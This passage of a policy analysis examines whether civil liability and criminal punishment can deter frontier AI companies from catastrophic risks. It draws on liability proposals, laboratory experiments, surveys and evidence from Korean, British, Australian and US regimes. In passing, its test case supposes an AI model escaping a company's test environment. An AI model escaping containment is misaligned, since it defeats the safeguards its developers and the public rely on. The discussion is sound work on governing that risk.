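The proposal fails if near misses are rare, because the necessary award would exceed what the company has if their yearly chance is below about 0.4%. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely accidents. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large disaster, so the award would have to reflect how closely the two are connected.

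Liability also deals poorly with races between developers. Weil wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that one laboratory's advance could push others to move faster and take less care, but that courts could not sensibly hold the first laboratory liable for what the others did.

The culpability principle sets another limit. An award of $20 billion on top of $1 billion in compensation looks like punishment. Many European courts would probably object if the company had been careful before the near miss, since it would then owe the largest payment in its history for an accident it could not reasonably have prevented.

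### Making rivals pay

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability, modelled on American funds that cover the debts of failed insurers. If one frontier AI company caused more harm than it could pay for, the others would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue.

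Suppose there are five companies with $100 billion each, and the four that did not cause the disaster pay the remaining $400 billion in equal shares. A precaution at the first company would save it $50 million a year in expected payments and save its rivals $200 million between them. The industry would save $250 million in total, which equals the expected harm prevented. But the first company would not spend $200 million to save itself $50 million, so its rivals would have to help pay or put pressure on it.

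Friedman expects the companies to do this by monitoring one another, sharing safety technology and forming mutual insurance arrangements, as some large law firms have done. That would also weaken the pressure to cut corners to stay ahead. But each rival might wait for the others to pay, and competition law could make agreements risky. Another weakness is that adding a precaution wouldn't lower a company's share under the proposed formula, because it doesn't reduce the company's computing power or revenue.

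Even the whole industry might not have enough money to cover the harm. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. In the example above, a $500 billion disaster would be enough to bankrupt all five companies. The scheme is acceptable for compensating victims, but using it as punishment would penalise companies for someone else's offence.

### Liability and the search for dangers

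Ramakrishnan objects more broadly to relying on liability after harm has occurred. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that the model can cause harm, which victims can use to prove causation. It also creates evidence that the company knew of the danger, which they can use to seek punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reason to avoid investigating their products. The problem is worse for frontier AI because the companies have most of the expertise and the public depends on them to discover the risks.

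Strict liability removes some of this disincentive, since victims no longer need to prove that the company was careless. But it makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the company, because that evidence may be all a victim needs. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company choosing whether to let people download a model or only use it through the company's servers. Downloaded copies leave no records with the company, so victims of an attack may never prove which model the attacker used. Both liability rules therefore reward the company for allowing downloads, but under negligence it also risks a court finding that decision careless.

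Negligence trials can also reveal more facts, because victims have to investigate how the company made its decisions. Under a negligence rule, lawyers inside the company can argue that good safety practices offer protection in court, which they can't argue under strict liability.

Liability might increase danger after an accident. A company that expects a ruinous judgment in a few years has little left to lose. It may take large risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, which economists call gambling for resurrection.

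Ramakrishnan suggests several changes to the law, including extra damages against companies that failed to look for harm or to hire independent investigators. If a company had not used such investigators before a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would be enough and concludes that the law must require companies to investigate risks in advance, with outsiders checking their work. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an earlier article, also treated civil liability as a useful supplement to regulation.

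Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should come first because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. This is a good argument for harms a company can pay for, but for a $500 billion disaster it depends on insurance or near misses, and nobody knows whether either would be available on the necessary scale.

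### Disasters that leave nobody to punish

The models show how a rational company would respond to known risks, but they do not estimate those risks. Nobody can verify that a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, or that a precaution halves that chance, and a different estimate could reverse the result. If the precaution reduced the chance by only a third, for example, it would prevent about $167 million of expected harm, which is less than its $200 million cost.

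The economic models also do not show whether punishing a careful company is wrong. In these models, a mistaken conviction matters only through its effect on behaviour, so any number of mistaken convictions would be acceptable if they reduced total losses. Anyone who thinks that people have a right not to be punished without fault has to argue for that right on grounds outside the models.

The models also assume that a court will exist to impose the penalty. If a company expects courts to function after only half of the disasters it might cause, the negligence threshold doubles to $400 billion and strict liability fails completely. If the disaster would kill everyone or destroy the legal system, the expected legal penalty, whether prison or a fine, is zero however severe the statute. Only measures that take effect before the disaster, such as licences, inspections, insurance premiums and penalties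 for omitting precautions, could still influence the company.

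## Experiments and surveys on liability rules and punishment

Economic models predict how liability should affect precautions, but researchers can rarely observe the precautions real companies take. A few economists have therefore tested liability rules in laboratory experiments, where participants decide how much money to spend on preventing harm to someone else. Guerra and Parisi think there is still too little experimental evidence to support the models' predictions. Because researchers cannot threaten volunteers with prison, the experiments also involve only compensation and fines.

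### Care under strict liability and negligence

In *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, Kornhauser and Schotter (1990) let participants choose how much to spend on making an accident less likely. According to a review by McAdams (1998), participants under strict liability at first took too much care and later too little, while those under negligence stayed closer to the best level. This is probably because a negligence rule gives people a target, whereas under strict liability they have to work out the right amount of care themselves. If so, negligence would have less of an advantage for frontier AI, where there is little agreement on what proper care involves.

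In that experiment, an accident harmed only the person who had to pay for it. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) added real victims in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*. They recruited 192 students in Jena, of whom 180 earned starting money by adding up numbers. Each potential injurer had 40 units, worth about €6.70, and in each round could pay one unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If an accident happened, another student lost all their money in the experiment.

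The students bought the precaution 50% of the time when they owed the victim nothing, 66% of the time under strict liability and 70% under negligence. The difference between the two liability rules was not statistically significant. Purely selfish people would never have paid without liability and would always have paid with it. Liability seems to have mainly influenced the students who described themselves as more selfish, since the others often paid anyway.

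### When injurers cannot pay

In half of the sessions, the victim stood to lose 50 units, more than the injurer had. This barely affected care. Under strict liability, care was 64% in these sessions and 68% in the others. Under negligence, it was 72% in these sessions and 69% in the others.

Bankruptcy may still matter despite this result. The precaution cost one unit and lowered the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it was worth buying for anyone with more than 25 units to lose under strict liability, or more than 20 under negligence. Every injurer had at least 35, so theory predicted that bankruptcy would have no effect. Scaled up to the test case, these students resembled a company that could pay $350 billion to $400 billion of the $500 billion loss. The experiment did not include injurers with 20 to 25 units, for whom negligence should induce precaution and strict liability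 should not.

Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) tested a much larger shortfall in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*. They had 240 students in Strasbourg play pairs of firms that were strictly liable for the same pollution. Harm was certain, but each firm could reduce it by choosing a level of care from 0 to 23. If neither took any care, the harm was 500 units. When the firms had assets of only 80 and 20 units, their average care fell from about 6 in the first round to almost zero in the twentieth. When they had 120 and 55 units, which was enough to make care worthwhile, they still chose levels of about 12 and 9 at the end, below the best level for society, which was 13.

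This agrees with the theory that firms which can't pay for most of the harm lose their reason to prevent it. The participants needed several rounds to behave this way. A company can't learn through repeated catastrophes, but it can hire people to calculate whether prevention is worth paying for.

The experiment also bears on Friedman's proposal that AI companies should cover a bankrupt rival's debts. Some pairs played under a similar rule, which made the richer firm pay what the poorer one could not. In theory this should have raised the richer firm's care from 16.1 to 19.6, but its care averaged 15.5 without the rule and 15.9 with it. However, Friedman expects his proposal to work by having companies monitor and put pressure on each other, and the richer firm in the experiment had no way to do either.

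*Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016) seems to contradict the theory. In its experiment, 160 students each decided how much to spend on making a harmful event less likely, and were strictly liable for the harm to another participant. Those who could lose no more than the 80 units they received each round spent an average of 33 on care, while those with unlimited liability spent 23.4.

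This is because a bankrupt firm hands over whatever it has left, so money it spent on care would have gone to the victims anyway. Spending on care therefore costs the firm little only if an accident is likely. In the experiment, the chance of an accident without care was about 87%. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the firm would almost certainly keep any money it didn't spend on care, so limited liability would give it hardly any extra reason to spend. The difference also disappeared when the experimenters left the probabilities uncertain, as they would be for a frontier AI model.

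### Weak enforcement, fines and blame

Courts don't catch everyone who causes harm, and strict liability may handle this better than negligence. In the experiment in *Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019), 196 participants chose between a harmless action and a more profitable one that was certain to cost three other people a total of 12 units, or about 30 euro cents. The negligence rule required compensation only when the harm exceeded the extra profit.

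When the harm exceeded the extra profit, participants without any liability rule chose the harmful action about nine times in ten. Under rules that were always enforced, they chose it less than a fifth of the time. When rules were enforced only half of the time, the harmful action still paid better on average. Participants then chose it 42% to 64% of the time under strict liability and 54% to 75% under negligence, depending on how profitable it was. Both rules therefore deterred people whom the expected penalty alone should not have deterred, and strict liability deterred more.

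But strict liability also discouraged people from harmful actions whose benefits exceeded the harm. Participants would have gained from these actions even after paying compensation, yet when enforcement was certain, they took the less profitable ones 83% of the time under strict liability, compared with 94% under negligence. An AI company might likewise cancel a well-run test that was worth its risks.

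Who receives the money also affects how much care people take. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) assigned 154 participants to be injurers and 154 to be victims, who lost 300 points (€6) if there was an accident. Injurers spent an average of 49 points on care when they owed nothing after an accident, 99 when they owed a fine of 270 points that went to charity, and 125 when they owed the same amount to the victim. Spending 45 points would have been cheapest for an injurer facing either payment, so many people took more care than their own interests required.

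These results suggest that compensation could prevent more accidents than a strict liability fine of the same size. The advantage may not extend to deliberate wrongs. Baumann and colleagues discuss an experiment by Desmet and colleagues in which people could lie for profit, and a fine seemed to deter repeated lying better than compensation did. They suggest that a fine can express disapproval when someone has clearly broken a norm. The manager in version C, who overrode a warning, fits that description better than the careful company in version A.

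Eisenberg and Engel (2016), in *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, tried to separate the effects of three parts of a negligence judgment: the statement of a standard, the blame for violating it and the order to pay. According to Deffains and colleagues' summary, each deterred harm independently. This supports the view that a finding of fault has a deterrent effect of its own, which a conviction without fault would lack. However, Deffains and colleagues found that strict liability made participants care about other people's losses at least as much as negligence did.

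### What managers say they would do

Criminologists have studied corporate crime by asking managers and business students about written scenarios. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson described managers who fixed prices, paid bribes, manipulated sales figures or broke pollution rules. Respondents said how likely they would be to do the same. They also estimated how likely various consequences were, and how serious these would be, for themselves and their company.

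Threats of punishment and of informal consequences, such as losing other people's respect, reduced respondents' stated willingness to offend, but mainly among those with weak moral objections to the act. Respondents who thought the act seriously wrong were unwilling to commit it, whatever the costs and benefits.

The scenarios resemble version C because the manager in each one knowingly does something forbidden. They are much less informative about version A, where the manager believes the test is safe enough and has no moral objection to it. The study also provides no basis for ranking a prison term against a billion-dollar fine, because it measured perceived consequences and imposed no real penalties.

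### From students to a company's board

None of the laboratory experiments simulated anything close to a catastrophe. The rarest accident had a probability of 1 in 100, ten times the yearly probability of the disaster in the test case, and the largest harm was €35.

| Experiment | Participants | Probability of harm | Largest harm | Share injurers could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | 192 | 1% or 5% | €8.33 | At least 70% |
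| Deffains and colleagues | 196 | Certain if chosen | €0.30 | All |
| Garcia and colleagues | 240 | Certain, but reducible | €35 | As little as 20% |
| Baumann and colleagues | 308 | 20% to 100% | €6 | Fixed at 90% |
| Lampach and colleagues | 160 | About 9% to 87% when known | €9 | At most 89%, or all |

Experiments with small stakes can still be useful. Arlen and Talley (2008), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, argue that an experiment's validity depends on its purpose and on the theory of behaviour behind it. If people in a simple game stop taking care when they cannot pay for the harm, that is good evidence that the economic argument is sound, but it does not show how much care a company would take with $100 billion at stake.

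The students in Jena bought the precaution half of the time with no legal reason to do so, but this is probably the least transferable result. They were spending a few cents of their own money to protect a fellow student in the same room. An AI company's board spends investors' money, faces competitors and will never meet most of the potential victims. It can also take advice and consider a decision for months, so it may behave more like the calculating company in the models.

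Different groups may respond to different threats. McAdams describes an experiment in which harsher punishment had more influence on students, while a greater chance of punishment had more influence on prisoners. Nobody has established whether senior AI executives are more like the students or the prisoners. Studies that present real managers with hypothetical scenarios avoid this problem, but they record only what managers say they would do, and McAdams notes that what people say often differs from what they do when money is at stake.

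### How people judge punishment without fault

One defence of the culpability principle is that a criminal conviction loses its force if courts also convict the blameless. Experiments published in 2010 by Paul Robinson, Geoffrey Goodwin and Michael Reisig provide some evidence for this. Participants read about real cases in which the criminal law had produced results that most people consider unjust. Afterwards, they said they were less willing to report crimes, help investigators and defer to the law. They stated these intentions immediately after reading about the cases, so the effect on actual behaviour could be much weaker.

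The argument also depends on the assumption that the public would regard convicting a careful company as unjust, which is doubtful. In *Torts as (Only) Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues (2024) gave people scenarios in which one party injured another, sometimes without negligence. Depending on the situation, a substantial percentage would have held a party liable even though it had not been negligent. Most imposed no liability when the injurer was not a company and the activity took place in its proper location and posed only the kind of risk people routinely impose on each other.

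A frontier AI test is almost the opposite of that case. It is an unusual and dangerous activity run by a company, so many people might want the company to pay however careful it was, even if the law did not allow it. Mock jurors told to apply a negligence standard often did so, but not after an innocent accident with a chemical. A jury might therefore find against the company in version A even under a negligence rule, which is supposed to protect it.

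People also seem to judge companies more harshly than individuals. In a 1989 study by Valerie Hans and David Ermann, students read about workers who fell ill after exposure to toxic waste. The students thought the employer was more reckless when it was the Jones Corporation than when it was Mr Jones, although the facts were the same.

Deffains and colleagues let participants express disapproval of one another after each round. Participants disapproved of those who had caused harm, even when the harm was smaller than the benefit and the person had paid full compensation. Because everyone who caused harm in this experiment had chosen to do so, the results do not show that people support punishment without fault, or that they would blame someone who had tried hard to prevent an accident.

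These studies mostly concern compensation or mild disapproval, and people may demand more proof of fault before they support a conviction. But little direct evidence supports the claim that punishing blameless companies would weaken respect for the law. The moral objection to punishment without fault does not depend on public opinion, because a conviction can be undeserved even if most people support it.

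### Public opinion on AI liability

Polls on AI show strong support for holding companies liable, but they don't show whether people think liability should depend on fault. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, about three quarters of voters wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from their technology. Voters could have agreed because they wanted victims compensated in every case or because they wanted reckless executives imprisoned. To find out whether the public rejects the culpability principle, a pollster would have to describe a company that took every reasonable precaution and ask separately about compensation, a criminal fine and prison for its managers.

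In two studies published in 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked more than 3,500 people about punishing AI systems themselves. Participants wanted to punish the systems even though they did not think the systems had the mental states that normally justify blame. They also doubted that such punishment would deter anyone or give offenders what they deserved. After a disaster, people may therefore strongly want punishment even if they can't say what purpose it would serve.

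## Statistical studies of comparable punishment regimes

In several countries, a company that causes deaths or a large spill already risks prosecution or ruinous claims, which are much higher stakes than the few euros that volunteers risk in laboratory experiments. Researchers can compare accidents before and after such a law took effect, or between companies that the law covers and companies that it exempts. Other things usually change at the same time, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. The studies also can't directly settle the argument about strict criminal liability, because the manslaughter and workplace safety laws discussed here all require some fault, and the main strict regime, for pollution, is mostly civil.

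### South Korea's threat of prison for chief executives

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act exposes managers to punishment more directly than the other laws do. KLRI's English text, *SERIOUS ACCIDENTS PUNISHMENT ACT* (2021), requires the person in overall charge of a business to set up a safety management system with the necessary staff and money, act to stop accidents from recurring, and obey government safety orders. If a breach of these duties leads to a death, that person faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $700,000). The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won, unless it exercised due care and supervision.

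The act therefore requires fault. It also means fewer situations fall under version B of the test case, where precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame, because it makes the chief executive personally responsible for organising safety. If nobody checked how the teams' precautions fitted together, a prosecutor can blame the chief executive for not having a procedure to check this. But the act would probably not apply to the blackout. Its main chapter protects workers. The chapter that protects the public from defective products defines a product as movable property, and an AI model on its developer's own computers probably doesn't qualify.

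Prosecutions have been slow. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, found that 73% of 1,252 cases under the act were unresolved, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants, more than three times the usual rate, so the need to prove a breach protects some of them.

Sentences have been light. *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) reports that trial courts had judged 228 defendants, including companies, by June 2026. The courts imposed 107 prison sentences but suspended all except nine. They fined 75 defendants and acquitted 16, and the published figures do not account for the other 30. In cases with a final judgment, the average fine on a company was 98 million won (about $70,000), or 2% of the maximum.

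The best-known case concerns a fire that killed 23 people at a factory of the lithium battery maker Aricell in June 2024. The trial court sentenced its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison. An appeal court reduced this to four years, and the Supreme Court upheld the shorter sentence on 20 October 2026. According to *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026), batteries had exploded three times in 2021 and 2022, and another exploded two days before the fire. Aricell had written rules on risk assessment, but the court held that they did not satisfy the act because they ignored the particular dangers of lithium. A court could likewise find an AI company's safety framework inadequate if it did not specifically address models escaping.

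A chief executive can sometimes avoid liability by delegating safety. In December 2025 a court acquitted one because the chief safety officer was the responsible manager, the first such ruling according to Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026). Under the Supreme Court's test in the Aricell case, the safety officer must make the final decisions within an allotted staff and budget, not just hold the title.

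Company heads can avoid prison even after repeated worker deaths. 김 (2026) reports in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* that on 24 November 2026 a court gave a suspended two-year sentence to the former head of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel, where four workers had died within ten months.

### The constitutional challenge

In March 2025 a Busan court asked the Constitutional Court to review the act's main provisions. Choi reports in *Busan District Court Appeals Division Requests First Constitutional Review* that the judges cited the principle of responsibility (the Korean culpability principle), equality, clarity and proportionality. They argued that managers cannot know every detail of every process, so a law that keeps punishing them harshly after accidents will eventually make most of them criminals.

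*중대재해처벌법의 위헌 여부 검토* (이, 2023) separates whether Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act punishes people without fault from whether its punishments are proportionate to their fault. The act should pass the first test because it applies only if the manager breached a duty and it exempts a careful company, as earlier Korean rulings on vicarious punishment required. It is less certain to pass the second, although judges can choose a fine or suspend the prison term.

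A different court had refused to refer the act to the Constitutional Court in November 2023, according to 민주노총's *중대재해처벌법 50인(억)미만 사업장 적용유예 연장 반대 의견서* (2023). *'11년 감형' 아리셀 박순관, 중처법 위헌 신청까지* (최, 2026) reports that Park also asked the Supreme Court for a referral. The Supreme Court evidently refused, since a referral would have suspended the case. No Constitutional Court ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

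### Whether the Korean act saved lives

Korean workplaces had been getting safer for two decades before the act. Accidental deaths fell from 15.56 per 100,000 insured workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021 (Kang 2022, *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*). A separate official count shows 644 deaths in 2022, the act's first year, and 598 in 2023 (*Fewer workers die at industrial sites*). In the first half of 2026 there were 253 deaths, 11.8% fewer than a year earlier, although 양 (2026), in *상반기 산업재해 사망 253명…역대 최대 감소에도 대형 제조업서↑*, reports that deaths rose at large manufacturing companies.

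A construction slump may explain much of the early fall in deaths. Bizhankook reports that construction starts dropped by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, and fewer building sites mean fewer deaths regardless of the law.

Park, Woo and Lee tried to separate the act's effect from such trends. The act covered companies with 50 or more employees from January 2022, but parliament gave smaller ones two more years. Using national statistics for 2017 to 2023, the researchers compared how accident rates changed in the two groups (a difference-in-differences design). They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths. They did find a fall in occupational disease in construction (a coefficient of −0.067), but this could be a chance result among several comparisons.

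The study's main weakness is that it covers only two years under the act and few deaths at the companies concerned. In 2020 only 132 of the 671 workplaces with serious accidents had 50 or more employees, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *80% of Companies with Major Accidents Last Year Applied Legal Grace Period*. Preventing a tenth of those 132 accidents would lower the yearly number by about 13, which is roughly how much it varies by chance. The study therefore rules out only a dramatic effect, and the act could still have had a smaller, useful one. Small companies may also have improved safety in advance because they knew the act would soon cover them, which would hide part of its effect.

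The Research Service's figures are no more encouraging about the act's effect. It found a significant fall in deaths only at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, which the act did not generally cover until January 2024. Either the act reduced deaths there unusually quickly, or something else caused the fall.

Companies have at least raised their safety budgets, which have grown faster than their research budgets, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). Some of that money may pay for paperwork that protects the chief executive in court. *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'* (김, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 parliament added an administrative penalty of up to 5% of operating profit for an employer whose safety breaches kill three or more workers within a year.

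### Corporate manslaughter in Britain and Australia

The drafters of the Korean act borrowed from Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, according to 민주노동연구원 (2025), a union research institute. The British act requires a gross breach involving senior management. The British government expected it to lead to 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, but it has produced only a few dozen convictions since it took effect in 2008.

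Most of the convicted companies were small or medium-sized. The first, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had about eight employees when a trench collapsed on a young geologist. In 2011 a court fined it £385,000, more than its annual turnover. The act was meant to make large companies easier to convict, but senior management's failures are still much easier to prove when the director also supervises the site. One of the larger companies convicted, CAV Aerospace, had received repeated warnings about dangerous stacks of metal before one fell on a worker. The case resembles version C, where a manager ignored a warning.

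No published study seems to isolate the act's effect on deaths. British workplace deaths have fallen by almost half since 2008, but they were falling long before that. A recession began the year the act took effect, and judges have since raised fines under the older health and safety law.

The Australian Capital Territory enacted Australia's first industrial manslaughter offence in 2003, and every state and territory had one by the end of 2024. These offences require at least negligence, and some require gross negligence or recklessness. Under most of them, courts can also imprison senior officers, for up to 25 years in Victoria. The first conviction came in 2020, when a Queensland court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling, a small scrapyard, A$3 million after a forklift killed a worker. The court also gave the company's two directors suspended prison sentences for recklessness.

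There is no convincing causal estimate of these laws' effect on workplace deaths yet. The states adopted them at different times, so researchers could in principle compare states. But Queensland has only a few dozen workplace deaths a year, so chance alone can move its total by 15% or more, and researchers would need many years of data to detect a modest effect.

### Strict liability and the move to small firms

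The best statistical evidence on liability without fault comes from pollution laws in the United States. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste whether or not they were careless, and many states later passed similar laws. These laws mainly recover costs, so evidence from them does not show what a criminal conviction would add.

In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1999) and *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), Anna Alberini and David Austin compared chemical spills in the late 1980s and the 1990s under different state liability rules. They could do this because states adopted strict liability at different times. Strict liability did not consistently reduce spills, and the results varied too much by chemical and statistical method to summarise in one figure. Some results were consistent with risky processes having moved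 to smaller firms, which have fewer assets to lose. The main weakness of both studies is that states with many spills have more reason to adopt strict liability, which can make the law look useless or even harmful.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested whether companies deliberately left dangerous work to judgment-proof firms, which have too few assets to pay damages. They compared American industries between 1967 and 1980, using workers' exposure to carcinogens as a measure of future claims. The number of small firms grew faster in the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole economy by about 20%.

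The researchers counted firms, not accidents, so their estimate does not show that safety got worse. Hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, such as lighter regulation of small employers or a general trend towards contracting out. The data end in the year Congress passed Superfund, so they cannot show how companies reacted to it. Superfund makes contracting out less attractive, because a company that arranges for someone else to dispose of its waste remains liable.

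More recent, better-designed work supports the basic mechanism. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision changed the law more in some parts of the country than others. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. The study measures self-reported routine emissions, so it is weaker evidence about sudden accidents.

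Requiring companies to show that they can pay for harm they cause seems to reduce that harm. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post a bond. Many of the smallest producers left the industry and environmental outcomes improved, while large producers barely changed. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. When Michigan closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20% compared with what the researchers would otherwise have expected. Insurers knew from thousands of earlier leaks which tanks were risky, but they have no comparable record for frontier AI.

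### Punishment compared with inspection

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence. Single measures, such as a new law or a punitive sanction, mostly had no statistically significant average effect, but combinations of measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The reviewers thought regular inspections combined with cooperation or education were promising. The main weaknesses are that the studies covered very different offences and often had poor comparison groups, and that it is hard to tell which measure in a combination worked.

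The strongest single piece of evidence is for inspection, because California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. At the inspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. But inspectors can also impose fines, so the experiment measured the combined effect of inspection and the threat of punishment.

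Amelia Haviland and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of penalties from that of inspections alone in a study of factories in Pennsylvania. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, whereas inspections without a penalty had no clear effect. The factories were not a random sample, and some had probably had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. Still, the result suggests that modest penalties reduce injuries when inspectors visit often enough to impose them.

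Publicity about a penalty may deter violations more than the fine itself. The American workplace safety agency used to issue a press release when a penalty exceeded a threshold, usually about $40,000. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above and just below the threshold, where the violations were almost equally serious. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson calculated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

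For frontier AI, these results favour penalties for failing to take precautions over penalties imposed only after a disaster. They do not show that strict liability deters more than negligence liability, because none of the studies compares the two for the same offence.

### Why frequent accidents say little about a single disaster

All these researchers had accidents to count. Suppose five AI developers each face the yearly risk assumed in the test case, 1 in 1,000. The chance of no disaster over 20 years would be 90%, or 95% if a new law halved the risk. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the law worked.

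A researcher would need about 46,000 company-years of data under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard, and nearly 70 disasters would happen during the study.

Counting small accidents in place of rare large ones works only if both have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Measures that prevent slips and falls do little to stop an explosion. An AI company could likewise reduce harmful answers or minor security lapses without making its test environment any harder for a model to escape. Counts of escapes would be more informative, if companies looked for and reported them.

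### The regimes closest to frontier AI

Frontier AI is built by a few rich developers, poses dangers that even they may not see, and changes within months. None of the regimes governs a field with all three features.

| Regime | Fault required | Companies it mainly affects | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's act | Breach of a safety duty, with an exemption for careful companies | Many small and medium-sized firms | No significant fall in deaths by 2023 |
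| Britain's 2007 act | Gross breach involving senior management | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | No causal estimate |
| Australian offences | At least negligence | Mostly small firms | No causal estimate |
| American pollution liability | None for clean-up costs | Firms of every size | Mixed, with more pollution where parent companies have protection |

The Korean act's penalties are the closest to those considered here for frontier AI harms. But most workplace deaths come from familiar dangers, such as falls and machinery, and inspectors already know the precautions against them. Few managers have gone to prison, so the act's disappointing record may also be due more to slow trials and small fines than to the threat of punishment being a weak deterrent.

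Among the comparable regimes, pollution liability deals with the risks most similar to those of frontier AI. Chemical hazards can stay hidden for years, and the harm can be more than the polluter can pay for. But the technology changes much more slowly than AI, and regulators have had decades to learn which precautions work.

The move to small firms would probably take a different form in AI. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a large developer cannot easily leave that work to them. It could instead run its most dangerous tests through a subsidiary or a contractor with few assets. Akey and Appel's results give reason to worry about that arrangement. One answer, based on Superfund's rule for companies that hand over their waste, is to keep the developer liable for tests it arranges but another company carries out.
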